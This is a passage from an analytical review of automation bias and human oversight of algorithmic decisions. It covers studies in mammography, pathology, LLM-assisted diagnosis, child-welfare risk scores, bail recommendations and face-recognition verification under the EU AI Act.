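The distinction is useful, but it is of limited help to a doctor in an emergency. The patient will either receive the drug in the next few hours or not, even if the disagreement is unresolved. A compromise is not necessarily safer, since a short course could carry some risk of bleeding and still fail to control the clot.

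### Objectivity and answerability

The embolism case shows a limit to what an objective second opinion could achieve. Whether there is a clot is a question of fact that a blind reviewer can help to answer, but how much risk of bleeding to accept to avoid a larger clot depends partly on what the patient cares about. A second algorithm might agree with PE-TER only because its developers had built in a similar balance of risks, and its agreement would be little evidence that this balance suited the patient.

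Kempt and Nagel's argument for consulting a human would hold even if the machine were more objective in every sense. An AI system could be blind to the first opinion, free of systematic error and perfectly consistent, yet unable to discuss its diagnosis or take responsibility for it. But a physician who is answerable for a diagnosis can still be wrong. Two doctors can exchange plausible reasons, agree, and overrule a system that had the correct diagnosis.

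Whoever gives the second opinion also does not have to be the one who answers for the decision. Under the rule of disagreement, an algorithm gives the second opinion, and physicians answer for the decision when the opinions conflict. This works best when the physicians can reach a diagnosis they understand. A physician who sides with an opaque system because of its record can take responsibility for trusting it, but still cannot tell the patient why its diagnosis is right.

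## Doctors shown a wrong first reading

Ploug and Holm, like Kempt and Nagel, worry that a doctor who has seen a machine's answer will struggle to judge the case independently. Researchers can measure this by showing doctors a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how often the wrong ones mislead them. In experiments, wrong answers strongly influence doctors, though the size of the effect depends on how experienced the doctors are and probably on whether they have already formed a view. A colleague's wrong answer has much the same effect as a machine's.

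### Wrong suggestions for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to categorize 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast images. A BI-RADS category helps doctors decide what to do next, though it is not a diagnosis. For example, it helps them decide whether to take a biopsy.

The researchers simulated an AI that suggested a category for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed it was a new product. Its interface appeared to evaluate each image and then displayed the results as a heatmap. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

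| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but still misjudged over half of the images with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which can lead to unnecessary tests.

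The inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying all 40 suggestions, 28 of which (70 per cent) were correct. The rates in the table imply that they were right on about 62 per cent of the images. They departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions and were wrong on four-fifths of the images with incorrect ones. They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad, and trusting the system less would not by itself have fixed that.

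*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers the experiment internally strong, partly because each radiologist read images with both right and wrong suggestions. It also warns against applying the figures to practice, because the experiment didn't use a real product. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and it is hard to know which way this affects the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so a system that rarely fails might mislead them more when it does. But radiologists may also look harder when a real patient depends on them.

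A more serious gap is that the radiologists never read the images without a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misjudged on their own. If those images were harder than the rest, the AI's suggestions did not cause all of the fall in accuracy. The experiment also cannot separate automation bias from anchoring, because no group saw the same suggestions attributed to a colleague.

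### Scans read with and without the machine's marks

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks were false alarms, including one on an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery branches off.

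Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the marks on the screen. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

The fall among inexperienced readers is good evidence that the marks changed their judgments, because the same readers saw the same scans with and without the marks. The result for very experienced readers looks more reassuring than Dratsch's, but each group had only three of the nine readers, and a false mark might well have swayed a fourth very experienced reader.

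The opposite mistake, in which software fails to mark a tumour, is more dangerous in cancer screening. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports a study in which these false negatives cut readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) from 71 to 39 per cent. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

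Those eye movements support the first of Skitka's two explanations for following a machine, since at least some of the problem was a failure to look.

### Faulty advice from a language model

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that this could make automation bias worse, since confident wording can hide weak grounds. None of the studies it found had tested this directly.

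*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent consulted ChatGPT, and those given the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

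Training and the freedom to ignore the tool were not enough to protect these physicians from its errors. But the comparison group could consult correct suggestions, so the gap between the two groups reflects both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. Measuring the harm alone would have required a third group working without ChatGPT.

A June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

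The nudge raised physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), as judged by reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. Because physicians received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, it is impossible to separate their effects.

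The traffic light, which was meant to reduce reliance on machines, was based on the average rating of three language models from different families. Each physician was therefore getting a second opinion on ChatGPT's answer from models that had seen that answer. A physician who saw a red light may have examined the case more carefully or may simply have believed the light. Either response would raise the score in this trial. If physicians mostly believed the light, the benefit would disappear on cases where the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

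The result suggests that a machine can help people catch another machine's errors even if it has seen that machine's recommendations. The trial did not test whether a human colleague rating the same recommendations would have helped as much.

Dratsch told RSNA that a different safeguard, making users feel accountable for their own decisions, might weaken automation bias. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested several ways of assigning responsibility. They recruited physicians through an online platform and analysed the results of 96, who worked through ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. Physicians made their own diagnosis, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise theirs if the two differed.

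The four groups of 24 physicians saw different statements about who was responsible. Those with full responsibility got 59.6 per cent of their final diagnoses right, almost the same as the control group's 59.2 per cent. Those who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6 per cent right, though this difference could be due to chance. The group reminded of responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI did best, with 71.7 per cent right, 12.5 points more than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

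So telling doctors that they alone are responsible may achieve little, while a well-timed reminder may help a good deal. Physicians who received the reminders agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so the reminders do not seem to have worked by making them resist the AI. The equal-responsibility group also revised more often but had the lowest accuracy, so revising more often did not guarantee better diagnoses.

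Liu and Wu's procedure has the same gap as Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. If the physician and the AI agreed, the physician moved straight on to the next case, so a reminder triggered by disagreement would never appear when the AI confirmed a physician's mistake.

### A colleague's diagnosis

In all of these experiments, doctors thought the advice came from a machine. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi, Barnhill and colleagues, 2022) instead measured how a colleague's diagnosis influenced 149 pathologists. Each pathologist classified 18 skin biopsies on a five-step scale from benign to invasive melanoma, then classified them again without knowing they were the same biopsies. In the second round, the researchers showed them another specialist's diagnosis for a random selection of cases and told them that no earlier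 diagnosis was available for the rest.

The other specialists' diagnoses were genuine, but the researchers always chose one that was more severe or less severe than the pathologist's own first reading. Pathologists can change their minds about a difficult slide without any prompting, so the researchers used cases with no earlier diagnosis as a baseline. Compared with those cases, pathologists were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe class after seeing a more severe diagnosis (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73), and 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe class after seeing a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59).

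Moving towards a colleague's view is sometimes right, since the colleague may have noticed something, but Elmore and colleagues found that earlier diagnoses also drew pathologists away from answers they had first got right. A patient could then have unnecessary treatment or miss treatment they needed.

Pathologists were poor judges of how much a first diagnosis influenced them. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, 31 per cent had said beforehand that they took no account of earlier reports, yet they were still 1.29 times as likely to raise the severity after seeing a more severe diagnosis. The figure was 1.64 for those who admitted to some influence, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. A hospital that shows reviewers the first diagnosis and asks them to disregard it is therefore relying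 on an ability that doctors may wrongly believe they have.

The real effect could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) gives two reasons why the trial may have underestimated the influence: some pathologists may have kept notes from the first round, and people may be harder to sway when they know they are in a study. However, these biopsies are notoriously difficult, and the senior author, Kathleen Kerr, speculates in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that this is why the effects were so large. She adds that difficult cases are the ones for which second opinions matter most.

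### The same advice under two labels

The pathology trial shows that people can be swayed without a machine, but it does not show whether a machine would have swayed them more. Comparing Dratsch's percentages with Elmore's relative risks would not help, because they measure different things. It would be better to give doctors identical advice and change only its supposed source.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short case history and a piece of advice, which was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but it was labelled as coming from an AI system in half of the experiment and from an experienced radiologist in the other half.

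Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI. The AI label reduced their ratings about half as much as an actual error did. The other doctors showed no significant preference.

Although the radiologists had a low opinion of AI, the supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses or those of the other doctors. The radiologists performed about 40 per cent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38 per cent better. Gaube and colleagues conclude that doctors generally tended to agree with advice, especially when they had less expertise in the task.

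This experiment is the best evidence that doctors are also swayed by wrong advice attributed to a person, but each doctor read only eight cases, so it could have missed a modest difference between the labels. Every doctor also received advice on every case, so, as with the mammograms, we can't tell how they would have done alone.

Individual doctors varied a great deal. About 28 per cent of the radiologists got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong, and a similar share got both right. Among the other doctors, 42 per cent got both wrong and 17 per cent got both right. Two cases are too few to judge any one doctor. None of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would be susceptible, so a hospital could not pick resistant reviewers from their CVs or from what they say about AI.

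A small experiment with more than 70 doctors provides tentative evidence that labels may matter more when a human and a machine have openly disagreed. The doctors had to settle such disagreements over heart tracings. Earlier opinions affected the accuracy of their decisions, and there were signs of a "prejudice against the machine", which varied with the doctors' backgrounds. To favour the human, these doctors had to reject the machine's opinion, whereas Gaube's participants could follow an AI system's advice without overruling anyone.

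### Doctors who keep their own answer

Radiologists' professional societies now warn about both automation bias and algorithm aversion in a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*. They note that recent studies cast doubt on whether a doctor and an AI tool will reliably correct each other's mistakes.

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on doctors who give a machine too little weight. It pools six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals, who examined knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and videos of the gut. In every experiment, participants recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI was simulated, and in most of the experiments it was right about 80 per cent of the time.

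Cabitza and colleagues sort each case by whether the doctor's first answer, the AI's advice and the doctor's final answer were right. This lets them count how often doctors gave way to wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice, which are Rosenbacke's two conflict errors.

When the AI disagreed with them, doctors kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. The rate was 87 per cent for the radiologists reading knee scans and 56 per cent for seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays.

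Doctors who started with the correct answer usually kept it when the AI gave wrong advice. Their odds of giving way were about a fifth of their odds of resisting. But doctors who started with a wrong answer were also reluctant to change it. Their odds of keeping it were nearly twice their odds of accepting the AI's correction. The paper gives two slightly different pooled values for each comparison, but both are in the same direction. AI advice raised average accuracy by only 2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures you use.

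Cabitza and colleagues call this reluctance self-anchoring, meaning that the doctors stuck to their own first answer. It isn't necessarily algorithm aversion, because people often discount advice from other people too, and no group received the same advice from a human. The spinal X-ray readers were an exception, since they accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it.

These results seem hard to reconcile with Dratsch's, where wrong suggestions did so much harm. The most likely explanation is that Dratsch's radiologists had a suggestion on the screen as they worked, while Cabitza's doctors had committed to an answer before seeing one. Gaube and colleagues similarly note that doctors typically ask a colleague for advice after their own initial review, and suggest that automatic advice could lead them to look for confirmation instead. But none of these experiments compared the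 two orders directly, and they differed in many other ways.

If order is the explanation, asking doctors to decide first protects well against a machine's errors but limits the benefit of its corrections. An AI system could give a completely independent second opinion that identifies the doctor's mistake and still make no difference, because the same doctor decides whether to accept the correction.

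### What hiding the first answer would remove

These experiments show that doctors who see a first answer are easily swayed by it. Hiding that answer would remove its influence, whether it came from a machine or a colleague, so the findings support blinding doctors to it but not replacing them.

The brain-scan experiment gives a rough idea of how much difference hiding the false marks would make. Without them, inexperienced readers would have correctly rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings instead of 7. Very experienced readers' results would not have changed. Each group would still have suspected a problem in 11 of 30 readings where there was no aneurysm, because the false marks did not cause those mistakes.

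Experts also misdiagnose some cases when they have not seen the first reading. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared ways of organising second opinions on 240 skin lesions. Errors were least common when every reviewer was a specialist in skin pathology and every lesion received a second opinion. Even then, second opinions did not substantially reduce misclassification, and reviewers still disagreed about early melanomas under every arrangement.

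Blinding would also not remove habits that doctors have picked up from AI in earlier cases. Vicente and colleagues (2025), who studied this problem with 86 medical students, write that imperfect systems may be "poor mentors" that pass their systematic errors on to users. A doctor trained alongside a program that misses a certain kind of tumour might learn to miss it too. Hiding the program's answer on a later patient would not undo that habit, and the doctor's agreement with the program would look like independent support.

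Blind reviewers also lose the help that a first reading can give. Most of the suggestions in the mammography experiment were correct, and doctors in Cabitza's studies became slightly more accurate after seeing the AI's advice. Many doctors would resist working blind. Most pathologists in Elmore's trial preferred to see an earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion, even though it could make them less accurate.

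A hospital could keep some of that help by revealing the first opinion after the second doctor has recorded their own, but whoever settled a disagreement would see both. Cabitza's results are a reason not to let the doctor who gave the first opinion settle it. A third doctor would have no answer of their own to defend, but might favour the human opinion, as the doctors reading heart tracings sometimes did. The hospital could reduce that risk by removing the labels and presenting both opinions in the same format, so that the third doctor had to judge them on the evidence in the scan.

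## Child-welfare screeners and judges overriding risk scores

Officials who review risk scores in real cases frequently override them, whereas doctors in experiments often follow wrong advice. Staff at a child-abuse hotline rejected about a third of the algorithm's most serious warnings, and a judge shown bail recommendations went against about a quarter of them. The scores still influenced these officials, though less than the premise of automation bias would suggest.

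### A fault in a hotline's risk scores

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. It scores each child from 1 to 20 for each risk, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

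The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros in place of the real values, so the tool had calculated some scores from wrong inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) treated this fault as a natural experiment, since deliberately showing workers wrong scores would have been unethical. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

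Workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, which they would not have done if they had simply followed the tool. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the recalculated score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, workers sent it for investigation about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. A low score therefore did not lead them into errors of omission in these cases.

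Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they sent reports with inflated scores for investigation about as often as correctly scored ones. They were more sceptical of mandatory labels that appeared only because of the fault, but still sent 57 per cent of those reports for investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all reports with the label.

It is unclear how many of those unnecessary referrals the label caused. Some families may have had recalculated scores just below the threshold, and workers might have investigated them anyway. A worker might also have complied to avoid asking a supervisor for approval, which is a different problem from trusting the tool too much.

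The tool did change which reports workers sent for investigation. They sent about 45 per cent both before and after it arrived, probably because the county investigates as many as it can afford. But among reports whose recalculated scores called for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the displayed score made little difference to decisions about the same kind of report. Perhaps the tool prompted workers to examine the records more closely in general, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that.

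The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right. The results of investigations are a better check. Among investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case in more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the reports that workers screened out.

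### What a screener can learn from the call

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, which still showed the correct history when the tool had counted it as zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Newer workers may not have the same habit of consulting the records.

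The tool displayed a score without an explanation or the inputs behind it. Seeing the inputs might have helped workers notice the fault, but it might also have led them to trust the displayed inputs and stop checking the records themselves.

A second algorithm using the same faulty queries would have received the same zeros and would probably have underestimated the same families' risk. It could have falsely confirmed the first scores even without access to them. An algorithm with its own access to the records could have revealed the fault, as the researchers' recalculation later did, but it would not have had the information the caller gave.

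When a neighbour tells the hotline that a violent former partner has moved back into a child's home, an algorithm that relies on agency records cannot take this into account if no agency has recorded it. A language model could use the information if given a transcript of the call, though a worker can also ask the neighbour how they know. The caller may be mistaken or have a grudge, but a reviewer who has this extra information can catch errors that reprocessing the original data would not reveal.

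### Bail recommendations that a judge did or did not see

The hotline study has no group of workers who handled the same kind of report at the same time without a score. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared bail decisions made with and without a score. Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* and say it is the first real-world randomised trial they know of that tests how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

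Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to give scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with local policies to recommend cash bail or a signature bond. The officer saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. Officers do not have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

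The latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests, using interim data from about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. A single judge held the hearings, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The percentages below come from counts in an earlier version of the paper (2024).

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
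|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge required cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Seeing the algorithm's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but the judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. The recommendation mainly affected who had to post cash bail. The overall share of people who had to do so hardly changed, at 25.2 per cent without the recommendation and 25.6 per cent with it.

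Measuring whether these decisions improved is hard. Researchers can see whether the police rearrest someone the judge released on a signature bond, but when the judge requires cash bail, they can't see what would have happened on a signature bond. Random assignment still lets them measure the change in errors.

Suppose the judge hears 1,000 cases without the recommendation and 1,000 with it, and grants 750 signature bonds in each group. Of the people given signature bonds, 190 commit a new crime and 560 do not in the first group, compared with 180 and 570 in the second. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would not commit a new crime on a signature bond. Ten more of them received one in the second group, so ten fewer faced unnecessary cash bail. The recommendation would have prevented ten signature bonds for people who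 went on to commit a crime and ten unnecessary uses of cash bail, although nobody could tell which people had benefited.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. Their analysis suggests withholding the recommendation in most cases and showing it only when the risk scores are fairly high and the violence flag is on. Even under that policy, the judge's error rate would fall by only about one percentage point.

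They also estimated that the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge, particularly on non-white arrestees, and would not have significantly reduced the number of people released who went on to commit a crime. The judge was clearly the better decision-maker if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better.

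The judge's advantage may not have come from extra information. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of hearings, while the judge required it in about 25 per cent, so a more lenient formula might have narrowed the performance gap.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to decide each case. This was close to a blind second opinion from another algorithm. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. A newer model might do better, but those inputs would still leave out what people said at the hearing.

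### Small effects on decisions and none on outcomes

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers more hearings and finds a similar pattern. Officers' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations on average, but the shift was larger in some high-risk cases. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent received signature bonds when the officer could see the assessment, compared with 58 per cent when the officer could not.

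These changes had no measurable effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. 28 per cent of people committed a new crime when the assessment was available and 27 per cent when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high risk scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little influence on behaviour, since they estimate it could deter only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If the scores predicted poorly, officers lost little by overriding them, and the trial provides little evidence of how they would respond to a better tool.

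The finding does not seem unique to Wisconsin. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

The type of task may help explain why these officials were harder to sway than many of the doctors in the experiments. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Algorithm aversion has mostly appeared in forecasting, where even the best predictor will often be wrong. An official who knows that nobody can reliably predict a family's future may feel freer to disagree with a score. But no study has given the same people both kinds of task, and the doctors and officials also differed in their training, workload and the quality of the advice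 they received.

### Why a low override rate does not prove automation bias

The Dane County judge departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 24.5 per cent of the hearings where it was visible. The Harvard Gazette reported that the judge rejected the recommendations in 30 per cent of cases, but that matches the rate of disagreement when the recommendation was hidden and the judge could not have rejected it.

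The judge agreed with the algorithm in 75.5 per cent of cases when shown its recommendation, but the half of the trial in which the recommendation was hidden shows that the judge would have agreed about 70 per cent of the time anyway. The evidence of influence is the difference between the two rates, and even that is not necessarily automation bias, because a reviewer who moves towards a good recommendation may be learning from it.

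Suppose a tool is right in 97 per cent of cases, and experienced reviewers would agree with it in 95 per cent without seeing its answer. If they override it 5 per cent of the time when they do see it, their override rate shows no drift toward the tool. Reviewers may also override rarely because their employer makes it difficult, as the hotline does by requiring a supervisor's approval. Removing that requirement could change the override rate without changing how much reviewers trust the tool.

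A higher override rate doesn't prove good judgment either. Two offices could each review 1,000 yes-or-no scores, 100 of them wrong, and each override 50. If the first office overrides only wrong scores, 50 errors remain. If the second office chooses its 50 at random, it corrects about five wrong scores and reverses about 45 correct ones, leaving about 140 errors, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed the scores.

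Both offices could truthfully tell a court or regulator that staff overruled the algorithm in 5 per cent of cases. To find out whether human review is working, an agency needs to know how often reviewers would disagree with the tool if they could not see its score, and whether they override wrong scores more often than right ones. The hotline workers did override wrong scores somewhat more often, rejecting 43 per cent of false mandatory labels compared with 34 per cent of all mandatory labels.

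### Overrides can be prejudiced too

A reviewer who rejects a risk score avoids its influence in that case but may be acting on their own prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low- and moderate-risk scores more often when the defendant was Black.

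Overrides like these would have made the results unfair even if the scores had been fair. A judge could have made each one after reading the file carefully and felt independent of the algorithm.

Selective adherence is a related problem, in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype and disregard it otherwise. Two survey experiments tested for this and for automation bias by asking participants to judge a teacher. Participants saw a prediction of the teacher's future performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

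Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

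When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suspect that a recent Dutch scandal over discriminatory checks on parents who claimed childcare benefits had made officials more alert to the danger. Selective adherence is therefore possible, but not every group of officials will show it. The evidence on automation bias is also mixed, since other survey research has found that people place great trust in algorithmic risk assessments even after being told that they are no better than a layperson's.

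The hotline study found no sign that workers followed the tool more closely for children of one race than another. After they began using it, workers investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, the investigation rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty either. In Dane County, the judge's departures from the PSA appear to have spared many non-white arrestees unnecessary cash bail. Those overrides may have prevented a racial gap, although human overrides widened one elsewhere.

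Hiding the score from reviewers would prevent selective adherence but leave their prejudices intact. A second algorithm would apply the same rule to every family, though that rule could have its own bias. Allegheny's tool learned to predict removals from home and repeat calls to the hotline, both of which depend on people's decisions. If callers had reported some families more readily than others for the same behaviour, another algorithm trained on those records could learn the same pattern.

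## Face-recognition matches checked by two people

At the Allegheny hotline, one worker reviews each risk score, but the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a face-recognition match before anyone acts on it. The second person adds less protection than one might expect, because both people normally know the software's result.

### What the AI Act requires

The rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which software tries to identify someone, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database of faces. Article 14(5), as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, bars any action or decision based on such an identification unless the identification "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

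Article 14(4) also names automation bias. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. This duty to inform people about the bias does not require hiding the output from them. The pathologists who said they ignored earlier reports still moved towards them, which suggests that good intentions offer limited protection.

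The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

One-to-one checks also fall outside the rule. The Act's description of biometric identification, reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A passport gate that compares a traveller with the photo in their own passport therefore does not need two human checkers. Under the Act's passage on real-time identification, also on DATUREX's site, no decision with an adverse legal effect should be based solely on the system's output. A police force exempt from the two-person rule would still need something besides the match to make such a decision.

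None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Without such a change, a police force could run an older system without the two-person check until that deadline, and a private company could do so indefinitely.

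### How a stated match sways people

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 paid volunteers in Maryland judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The researchers excluded 33 who failed an easy check with celebrity faces. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs on a seven-step scale, from certain that the photographs showed different people to certain that they showed the same person.

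One group saw only the faces. Another group also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and believed it was a computer's decision. A third group saw the same labels but believed they came from a human. For each pair of faces, half of the volunteers in each of these two groups saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so on average the labels were worthless as evidence.

| Earlier decision shown | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly judged the same |
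|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

Overall accuracy varied only between 73 and 75 per cent, because a "same person" label led to more false matches but also slightly more true ones. That average is not very reassuring for checks under Article 14(5), which cover only cases in which the software has declared a match. The checkers must catch false matches, and the volunteers were worst at this when they saw a "same person" label.

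Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out why. It separately measures how well people can tell matching faces from non-matching ones and how much resemblance they require before calling two faces the same. The labels had no clear effect on how well volunteers could distinguish the faces, but volunteers accepted a weaker resemblance after reading "same person" than after reading "different people".

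This fits Skitka's explanation that people look at the evidence but discount it. Telling checkers to look more carefully may therefore achieve little.

Whether volunteers attributed a label to a computer or a human made almost no difference. Compared with a "different people" label, a "same person" label raised the rate of false matches by 8.7 percentage points when they attributed it to a computer and 8.3 points when they attributed it to a human. Yet 18 per cent said they did not trust other people to identify someone, while only 8 per cent said the same of computers. As with the doctors who received identical advice under two labels, the effect looks more like anchoring than a special deference to machines.

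The volunteers were not trained examiners, and they did the task on paper at the end of a session of other tests. The difference between the two labels is the firmest result, because the uncertainty ranges for "same person" and no label overlap slightly. Volunteers who saw no label still accepted about a fifth of the false matches, so hiding the software's answer would not prevent most of these errors.

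Later studies suggest that algorithms influence people more when the task is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that volunteers relied more on an algorithm's decision when the faces were masked. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested whether time pressure has a similar effect.

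The 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. For each pair, they gave an answer, saw a simulated system's decision, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. It was wrong on six pairs, which the researchers chose because a real algorithm had found them close to the borderline.

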